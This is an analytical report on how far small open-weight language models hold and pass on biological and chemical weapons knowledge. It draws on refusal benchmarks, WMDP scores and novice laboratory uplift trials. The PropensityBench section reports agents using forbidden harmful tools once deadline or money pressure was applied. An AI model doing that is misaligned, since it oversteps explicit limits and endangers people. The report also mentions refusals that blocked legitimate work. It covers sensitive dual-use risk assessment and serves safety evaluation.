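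The Next Web took the result from another outlet's report and does not give the number of tasks, so it is hard to generalise from the zero. Dual-use tasks are also ambiguous by design, since a vaccine researcher might have good reason to ask for the same help. A model that assists with such work might still refuse someone who announces a plan to kill. Claude's refusals may also have blocked legitimate work. Even so, the result is difficult to reconcile with a simple rule that larger or more capable models refuse more.

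Flagships from other companies also vary widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports scores collected in November 2025 for six of them, none of which is a small model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which 1 is the best possible score, they ranged from 0.40 for xAI's Grok-4 to 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored 0.47. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, also open-weight, scored 0.66, slightly above Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six scored at least 0.92 on an easier set, SimpleSafetyTests, so a large difference between models can show up on one set of questions and not on another.

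### Agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The agents worked on simulated jobs in biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself). Each job had a permitted tool and a forbidden one, and the instructions explained the harm that the forbidden tool would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, and the researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about deadlines, money or other pressures. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it used the forbidden tool.

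Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models differ in size but belong to the same generation. Without pressure, the 8-billion-parameter model used the forbidden tool in 37.6 percent of scenarios and the 70-billion-parameter model in 11.9 percent. Under full pressure, the figures rose to 66.5 and 55.4 percent. The larger model used the tool less often both times, but the gap shrank from about 26 percentage points to 11.

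Outside that pair, the scores follow model size less closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading hosted model at the time, had the worst score under pressure, at 79 percent. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, which can run on a single consumer card, scored 22.9 percent, far better than Llama's 70-billion-parameter model. Across all the models, Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between these scores and standing on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. They conclude that general capability and safety under pressure are largely unrelated.

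Twelve models are too few to establish that, because a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.6. LMArena rankings also measure capability, which is only loosely related to size. More importantly, an agent that breaks a rule to finish its job differs from a chatbot that answers a malicious user. A model could behave safely in one situation but not the other, so PropensityBench is indirect evidence of how models respond to people seeking help with a weapon or a drug.

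### Where size matters more

Together, these tests suggest that the smallest models may well refuse less often than larger models in the same family, but that above a few billion parameters, the developer's choices affect refusal more than size does. Someone who wants to know whether a particular small model will refuse has to test it, because they can't tell from its parameter count.

A small model that complies often also does not necessarily give instructions that work. In *SafeRBench*, GPT-4o rated the practicality of each answer, and the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 60 out of 100. The model with 235 billion parameters scored 51, partly because it refused more often. The smaller model is still unlikely to give instructions that work as well as those of a model almost 400 times its size. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with human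 judgements, but the people were also judging text, and nobody tested whether the instructions worked, so a fluent, orderly answer could have scored well even if it was wrong.

Size more clearly affects whether a model's answers are correct and who can run it. Larger models generally have more specialist knowledge. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model and a 700-billion-parameter model both answer 40 percent of harmful requests. The larger one will probably give more correct answers to difficult technical questions, but far more people can run the smaller one at home.

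## How much dangerous knowledge can a small model hold, and why does it rise?

A model that runs on one consumer graphics card can hold much of the textbook knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons. On the most widely used test, a model with 1 billion parameters shows about half the knowledge of one 400 times its size. Small models keep improving because developers train them on better data, teach them to reason and connect them to web search. However, their problem-solving seems to be improving faster than their store of facts is growing, and they still make many mistakes about facts that are rarely written down.

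### What a multiple-choice test can show

A public test made of real weapons questions and their correct answers would amount to a weapons manual. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need and removed any that seemed too sensitive to publish. The first version had 4,157 questions. A later version has 3,668, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on suppressing such knowledge in models.

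Testers usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and count the most likely letter as its answer. The model doesn't have to write a response, so one that would have refused still gets a score. This helps separate hazardous knowledge from the compliance rate.

Li and colleagues explain that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't pick the right answer out of four probably lacks the knowledge to be much help, but one that can may still be unable to combine the facts into a working series of steps. A high score also doesn't establish uplift, since an unskilled person could find some of the biology material by searching online.

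The chemistry questions are based on what someone would need to know to make and use chemical weapons and explosives. They were not designed to cover illegal drugs. Of the 412 chemistry questions in the first version, 130 test general knowledge and only 78 concern synthesis. A high chemistry score is therefore weak evidence that a model could help someone make a drug.

To check whether the public questions are a good proxy, Li and colleagues compared them with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Both before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge, each of two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, but the evidence comes from only two models. The withheld questions were also multiple-choice, so the comparison cannot show that either set predicts what a person could make.

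### Scores by size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose with size, from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest. The pattern was similar in the other WMDP subjects and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

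These scores make small models look more knowledgeable than they are, because guessing alone earns 25 percent. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Then

score = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

and solving for k gives

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

By this formula, the smallest Llama model knows 40 percent of the answers and the largest knows 80 percent. A model small enough for a phone has evidently learned much of what the test covers, but doubling that knowledge took 400 times as many parameters. The formula is only approximate, because a model that rules out two wrong options and then guesses will score 50 percent on such questions, which the formula counts as knowing a third of the answers.

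The table adds two models from 2023 that Li and colleagues tested and three models from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares Meta's coding model with other open-weight models.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Biology score | Corrected for guessing | Chemistry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | 1 billion | about 55% | 40% | – |
| Zephyr-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 65.5% | 54% | – |
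| Code World Model | 2025 | 32 billion | 78.1% | 71% | 64.6% |
| Yi-34B | 2023 | 34 billion | 76.3% | 68% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 billion | 86.3% | 82% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 400 billion | 86.4% | 82% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | about 85% | 80% | – |

The two models with just over 30 billion parameters came out about two years apart, yet their biology scores differ by less than two percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because Meta designed the newer model for programming and the two tests used different versions of the question set, but it is a reason to doubt that small models' hazardous knowledge rises as quickly as their scores on other tests.

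The three largest models all score around 85 percent. They may have reached a practical ceiling, since some questions in any large test are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. WMDP is therefore less useful for comparing today's leading models, though it can still distinguish a very small model from a medium-sized one.

### Harder questions about biology

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes harder tests. The company was preparing to release Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and compared it with 12 other open models. One was Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters that Meta released in August 2026. It counts as small because it can run on as little as 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Notebookcheck's *Meta Muse Glimmer runs offline on one GPU*.

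The tests come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Each question in its molecular biology test has four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. There are 15 ways to select at least one statement from four, and 1,023 ways from ten, so a blind guess is right less than 7 percent of the time even on the shortest questions.

| Test | Lowest of the 13 models | Highest | Human expert reference |
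|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 43.2% | 59.3% | 33% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 48.3% | 61% | 31% |

Muse Glimmer therefore scored at least 43.2 percent on the first test and 48.3 percent on the second, above the expert reference on both. It was at most about 16 points behind the best model on the first test and 13 on the second, even though some of the other models were more than ten times its size.

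The second test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, including work with pathogens that could serve as weapons. Its questions are closer than WMDP's to the practical ones that arise in a laboratory. However, the expert baseline measures only written answers to questions matched to each expert's field. A model that answers half of the questions correctly still cannot do the physical work of an experiment, which an expert who answers only a third can do. Reflection AI warns that the molecular biology test does not show whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's performance.

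Reflection AI ran the tests itself, and high scores for other open models supported its argument that Beam would add little risk. The exact scoring leaves little room for favourable judgement, but an independent test of Muse Glimmer would be better evidence.

### Does familiarity with toxic compounds matter?

*Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* takes a different approach to chemistry. It tested 12 open-weight models on 2,000 chemicals, half of them toxic and half not, and measured how well each model could predict their structures. Chemists often write a molecule's structure as a line of text, and a language model can assign a probability to each piece of that text. The study used these probabilities to calculate perplexity:

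perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Here N is the number of pieces and p is the probability the model gave each correct piece. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely pieces. All 12 models had a lower perplexity for the toxic compounds than for the non-toxic ones, so they were more certain of the toxic structures.

The measurement doesn't fully support the study's interpretation of this result as a risk built into the models' core knowledge. A model that can predict a compound's structure may not know how to make it, just as a person can draw the structure of caffeine from memory without knowing how to synthesise it. Low perplexity also doesn't show whether a model can name the right conditions, recognise a failed reaction or explain how to purify a product.

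The result may also have an innocent explanation. Regulators, doctors and toxicologists write a lot about harmful substances, so the toxic compounds may have appeared more often in the training text. The study acknowledges that such patterns could be the cause.

The study counted a substance as toxic if it carried the international "health hazard" label, which covers dangers such as cancer, organ damage and harm to fertility, and appears on petrol. A different label, the skull and crossbones, marks the most acute poisons. The toxic half of the list is therefore not a list of weapons, and the result is better evidence about what is in models' training data than about what they can help someone make.

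### How far do small models trail the best ones?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in August 2025 that models running on a single top gaming graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

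According to Epoch's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 26 percent in July 2024 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. That is about what random guessing would score. In May 2025, DeepSeek released a model of almost the same size that scored 61 percent.

However, the lag depends heavily on what a test measures. Tencent's 4-billion-parameter Hunyuan model, released in August 2025, scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released ten months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, it scored 52 percent, close to Claude 2.1, which was by then more than 20 months old. Tuning for GPQA may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that broad tests reward stored facts, and a small model has fewer of them.

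More recently, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure does not replace the estimate for gaming cards, because the leading open-weight models are far too large to run on one card.

Epoch's scores allow a rough check of the older estimate. A Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, which takes up about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits, came out in February 2026. It scored 144.9 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. That falls between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released a year earlier, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released ten months earlier. This suggests a lag of 10 to 12 months, at the upper end of the original range. But this is one model, its score could plausibly lie anywhere from 141 to 151, and Epoch tested the version that Alibaba hosts, not a compressed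 copy on a home computer.

These estimates are for general capability. Nobody has published a comparable lag for hazardous knowledge or for how actionable a model's answers about weapons are. The contrast between GPQA and MMLU-Pro suggests that the lag for these could be longer.

### Why models of the same size improve

Training data are one reason small models hold more dangerous knowledge than they used to. A small model has limited capacity, so the choice of data matters a great deal. Developers can remove repeated and low-quality text, add more textbooks and scientific papers, and train for longer. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion.

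The choice of data also determines what a model is good at. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested five open models on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters, did worse than much smaller models, which the study attributes to training data that favoured reasoning and code over trivia. A small model could likewise be unusually strong or weak in chemistry for its size because of the data chosen to train it.

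Another reason is distillation, which DeepSeek used to make its smaller R1 models. A large model can write clear explanations and worked solutions on almost any subject, and the smaller model learns from these instead of having to work out the same methods from ordinary web text, which is full of gaps and errors. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta made Muse Glimmer this way from its larger Muse model. Much of the computing power behind a distilled model goes into the larger one, which is a problem for rules that count only the computing power used to train the released model.

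Distillation can raise a model's scores without adding parameters. The original Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size from the same series on outputs from R1, and it scored 62 percent. On MMLU-Pro the gain was much smaller, from 70 to 74 percent. The extra training seems mainly to have improved the model's use of knowledge it already held.

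R1's outputs also contained written reasoning, so part of this gain comes from a change in how the model answers. A reasoning model uses more computation with each intermediate step it writes, and it can check its work or try another approach. A small model can therefore partly make up for its size by taking longer. In *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, larger models usually did better, but Qwen3's reasoning models outperformed the average model in the next size class up. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the average "small" model. Some models from other developers did worse than the class below them.

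Compression, such as rounding the parameters to 4 bits, lets a larger model fit on the same graphics card. It does not make a model of a given size more capable.

Some newer models also use only a small share of their parameters for each piece of text, which makes them much faster. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model that used 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time scored 86.9 percent on a set of harmless decision tasks, while a model that used all of its 27 billion parameters scored 86.5 percent. All 35 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, but the faster model can answer in a reasonable time on a slower computer.

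Models with a few billion parameters can now do well on the same tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 48.9 percent with 0.8 billion parameters, 76.8 percent with 4 billion and 82.2 percent with 9 billion. Tripling the size to 27 billion added only about four points. On tasks like these, adding parameters soon brings little benefit.

A model that can search the web needs to store fewer facts. It can look up a boiling point, or find and read a paper, and use what it finds in an answer. Developers now train small models for this kind of work. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, reports Meta's claim that the model does well on tests of searching and using software tools.

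Someone planning misuse may run the model on a private computer, but its web searches go to companies that can log them. Anything the model finds is already public, so it can provide uplift only by finding, combining or explaining the material better than the person could alone. Testing a model without search may underestimate what it can do with search, but adding search makes it harder to tell how much the model itself has stored.

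### Limits on stored knowledge

A model cannot store an unlimited number of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and estimated that a model can hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that gives

8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes

By the same estimate, a model with 30 billion parameters could hold 7.5 gigabytes and one with a trillion could hold 250. The estimate applies to facts that appeared about 1,000 times during training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about half as much. Real training text is much less tidy than invented biographies, so the estimate is only a rough guide to how much a model can hold.

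Two gigabytes is still enough to hold the plain text of well over a thousand 500-page books, at a little over 1 megabyte each. The storage limit alone therefore can't keep a small model from learning a narrow technical subject. But a general-purpose model also has to learn history, law, cooking, programming and dozens of languages, and common facts crowd out rare ones.

The *Jeopardy!* study shows how much common knowledge a small model can keep. The main model it tested is a 9-gigabyte file, about 8,000 times smaller than its training text. All five models in the smaller comparison, at 4.7 to 19 gigabytes, came fairly close to Watson, the IBM computer that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011. But quiz writers choose facts that many viewers have a chance of knowing, so the test favours the facts a small model is most likely to have kept.

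Questions about medicines are a harmless way to test whether a model knows less common facts. *LABEL* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models on which conditions a drug treats and which conditions make it unsafe to take. Each type of question covered 600 pairs of drugs and conditions, and guessing would score 20 percent.

| Parameters | What the drug treats | When the drug is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.5% | 22.2% |
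| 1.5 billion | 45.7% | 25.3% |
| 3 billion | 45.3% | 24.2% |
| 7 billion | 50.8% | 23.8% |
| 14 billion | 49.8% | 27.2% |

Scores on uses rose with model size up to about 7 billion parameters, but even the largest models scored only slightly above chance on warnings. One likely reason is that people write less about warnings. Wikipedia mentions 17 percent of the uses in the test and only 7 percent of the warnings. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether a much larger one would do well on warnings.

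Something similar may apply to weapons and drug synthesis. Published accounts tend to describe what worked and may leave out the failures and small precautions that experienced chemists take for granted. If so, a small model could describe the main idea correctly but omit the detail that prevents a fire. This is an inference from medicines, since no published test has compared the two kinds of fact for weapons.

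Multiple-choice tests also understate the difference between small and large models, because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on medical questions. The larger models led by an average of 8.7 percentage points when the possible answers were shown, and by 13.4 when they weren't. Someone who asks a chatbot for help doesn't supply four possible answers, so the gap in practice is probably wider than WMDP scores suggest.

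Small differences in accuracy also add up when a task depends on many facts. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 57.6 percent and a Mistral model with 24 billion scored 89.3 percent. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, scored 98.6 percent but is too large to run on one consumer graphics card. The Mistral model scored only 9.3 points lower than GLM-4.7 but made more than seven times as many mistakes.

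Suppose that a procedure depends on ten independent facts and that each model gets a fact right as often as it answered those questions correctly. The chance of getting all ten right would be

- 0.576^10 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 percent, for the 3-billion-parameter model
- 0.893^10 ≈ 0.32, or 32 percent, for the 24-billion-parameter model
- 0.986^10 ≈ 0.87, or 87 percent, for GLM-4.7

Real errors are not independent, and some do no harm. A skilled user would notice others, but a novice is less likely to, and a small model may state a wrong temperature as confidently as a right one.

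On MedXpertQA, the most difficult test in *Medmarks*, the large models scored about 29 percent and the smallest about 15 percent. Someone who switched from a small model to a large one would still get wrong answers to most questions like these.

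## Does a model's help let novices do work they could not do before?

Language models have helped novices a great deal with written biology problems. In the largest laboratory trial so far, however, novices with models were no more likely to finish the work than novices with only the internet. Most of the models in these trials were leading closed ones. No trial described here measured how much a small open-weight model helps novices, so any answer for small models has to be inferred from results with other models.

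### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

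Participants had safety training but no instruction in the work itself. They received a goal for each task and had to find a method, learn the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before the random assignment. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

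The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference is small enough that two more successes in the model group would have reversed it.

The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. In the model group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Model users also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7 percent compared with 62.5 percent) and statistically significant. But this comparison excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and their reasons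 may have differed between the groups.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models apparently helped people start the tasks and get further, but few people in either group finished.

### How much help the result leaves room for

The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence of tasks. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish. The researchers calculated that if models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

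To get more out of the data, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. It estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies in that range. For a task that 20 percent of novices can do with the internet alone, the figures give

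- 0.74 × 20 ≈ 15 percent at the bottom of the interval
- 1.42 × 20 ≈ 28 percent at the central estimate
- 2.62 × 20 ≈ 52 percent at the top

The interval is therefore consistent with models somewhat lowering a novice's chances, making no difference, or more than doubling them. In this analysis, the probability of at least some benefit was 85.5 percent. The researchers chose the analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the interval's upper limit still makes a fivefold or tenfold gain on a typical task unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

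A modest gain on each task could in principle become a large one over a whole project. If models multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the combined effect would be

1.42^3 ≈ 2.9

The trial gives no sign of this. The same statistical model estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the three central tasks as a sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The tasks were probably not independent, since a person careful enough to succeed at one is more likely to succeed at the next. Even a ratio of 2.35 would raise completion from 6.6 percent to only about 16 percent.

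The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so participants didn't have to buy equipment or obtain restricted materials. Hong and colleagues had also simplified some of the work, particularly the DNA assembly. Success was therefore easier than it would be in a real weapons project. But a determined person could work for longer than eight weeks, and the researchers warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

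### A pilot with ten people

A smaller laboratory trial slightly favoured the model. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none of whom had laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a harmless human protein. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

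On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and a laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three of the four and two of the three. With groups this small, the difference could easily be luck. If ChatGPT had no effect, random assignment would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about 26 percent of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised both groups' results.

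The observations are more informative than the totals. In preparatory sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it often gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based version used in the trial seemed to avoid this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that future studies should focus on where and how a model helps, because trials of this kind will rarely be large enough for firm statistical conclusions.

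### On a computer, the gain is much larger

SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, studied biology work that people can do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used several leading models, and others had only the internet.

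Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of successes to failures with and without models. Accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. With a 5 percent baseline, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 12 to 27 percent with models, which is a substantial improvement even at the low end.

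Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments, they scored 27.7 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for experts and 5.1 percent for novices without models. On the test about laboratory work with human pathogens, they scored 41.3 percent, compared with 31.0 percent for experts and 10.4 percent for novices without models. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5 percent to the novices' 25.3 percent with models.

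The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on these three tests. Only ten of the 57 novices took the written tests, and some participants had previous experience evaluating or prompting language models. The large difference between novices with and without models is stronger evidence that models help, though the study was not blind and the ten took turns working with and without models instead of being randomly assigned.

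The advantage disappeared on a long virology design problem, where people with models scored 53.4 percent and people without them scored 58.2 percent. Everyone had received the scientific paper behind the problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If they are right, much of the models' value elsewhere may have come from finding and condensing sources. But the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the version given to human participants.

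Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with models had no apparent difficulty getting past safeguards. The figure comes from an AI model's classification of participants' notes, so someone who struggled but didn't write about it would count as having had no difficulty. The figure also applies only to the safeguards on the models in this study, so it doesn't show how often any particular open-weight model refuses.

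### Why good answers did not become finished work

The laboratory and computer trials measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. A person completes a written test by giving the correct answer, but in a laboratory they also have to recognise that the answer is correct, act on it by hand, notice when something goes wrong and do the same for the next step.

Even on tasks done at a desk, novices using models sometimes scored lower than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent on its own, almost twice the score of novices who had models to help them. Many participants checked the models' answers, but a novice may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Test questions also come from experts who know which details matter, whereas a beginner may leave out a detail the model needs.

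In Hong and colleagues' trial, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for DNA assembly. Model users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells.

Some things are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the end, people who had models found them less useful than they had in the second week, while those without them had become more convinced that a model would have helped. Asking people how much a model helps is therefore a poor substitute for comparing results.

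### Evidence on chemistry and drugs

The trial with the most evidence on chemistry tested planning, not practical work. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). One group used a search engine, another used a language model from the start, and the third wrote a plan with a search engine and then revised it with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing whether a model had been used.

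An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when the model helped write a plan from scratch and when it helped revise one. Only radiological plans met the standard. In chemistry, 69 percent of the experts' ratings placed the model's instruction at expert level or higher, but the experts found no technical improvement over plans written with a search engine. The improvement in practical aspects of revised chemical plans, such as avoiding detection, came close to the threshold.

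An expert can therefore find a model's explanations excellent even when its users' plans are technically no better than those of people with a search engine. The strict standard may also have hidden smaller gains. The study found no material uplift for biology, while Zhang and colleagues found a large gain on biology questions. Answering individual questions differs from writing a complete plan, in which a serious mistake at one stage can spoil the rest.

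An earlier exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, also found no clear benefit from using a language model to plan a biological attack. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND gave 15 teams either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (P = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

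Nobody carried out any of these plans. The laboratory evidence comes entirely from biology, and none of the trials described here involved making an illegal drug. Growing cells requires cleanliness and regular attention over several days, while chemical synthesis has different difficulties and more immediate dangers, so a ratio of 1.42 for biological tasks can't simply be applied to a drug or a chemical weapon. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could repeat a task, and those who used a model needed fewer attempts to grow cells. A drug maker can also repeat a small batch, but it is not known whether a model would reduce the number of failed batches.

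### Does tacit knowledge still protect?

In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Many people expect novices who lack this practical skill to fail even with good instructions.

One of their examples is the Norwegian ultranationalist whose bomb killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. He was not a trained chemist, but he completed the complex chemical work needed to make the explosive. They also look at scientists' past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. They conclude from these cases that much of what makes a difficult technical project succeed can be put into words, so a language model can supply it.

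Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live, dangerous virus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

Their exercise does not establish this, because no novice followed the guidance in a laboratory and no comparison group tried to do the same with a search engine. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models also gave many participants accurate accounts of procedures, but 73 of the 77 people with models failed to complete the central tasks.

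The Norwegian case shows that a lack of formal training doesn't always stop people, but it doesn't show how often it does, because those who gave up or injured themselves are less likely to become case studies. Success at making an explosive is also poor evidence that a novice could work with viruses. The bomber didn't use a language model, and if ordinary written sources were enough for him, the case is evidence that people can overcome a lack of tacit knowledge, but not that a model would have added much.

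Many researchers still consider a lack of practical skill a serious obstacle. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI gives non-experts easier access to biological information, but that their limited tacit knowledge and experimental skills remain significant barriers.

The best evidence for Brent and McKelvey's view may come from Hong and colleagues' trial, although its other results count against that view. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because a mentor usually teaches people sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor. Videos and repeated practice seem to have taught them much of what they needed.

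Far fewer people completed the DNA assembly, which depended heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials. That information can be written down, but the models often got it wrong, so incorrect information was part of what kept novices from finishing. Tacit knowledge may still have mattered at other points, particularly in producing the virus. But if the models' errors were a large part of the problem, more accurate models could help novices considerably, even if they were no better at teaching manual skill.

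### What this means for small models

The table shows which models each trial used. It includes a planning trial by Reflection AI, the developer of Beam.

| Trial | People | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | Closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Laboratory work | ChatGPT o1, closed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Problems on a computer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and others |
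| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written attack plans | An unnamed model before its release |
| Reflection AI | 20 | Written plans | Beam and Kimi K3, both open-weight |

Reflection AI's trial is the only one in the table that clearly used open-weight models, but both are flagship models, not small ones. Participants' plans scored an average of 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. These averages compare the two models with each other, so they don't show how much either adds to a search engine, and they don't separate a model's knowledge from its willingness to answer. Brent and McKelvey also used an open-weight model, a version of Llama, but it was large and they did not test whether it helped novices.

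The older trials may still be a rough guide to today's small models. Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a gaming card trail the leading models by 6 to 12 months in general ability. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, so by late 2026 a good small model may be about as capable overall as the models used in the trial. The trial's models also ran without safety filters, so the trial is more relevant to an open-weight model without safeguards than to an ordinary hosted chatbot.

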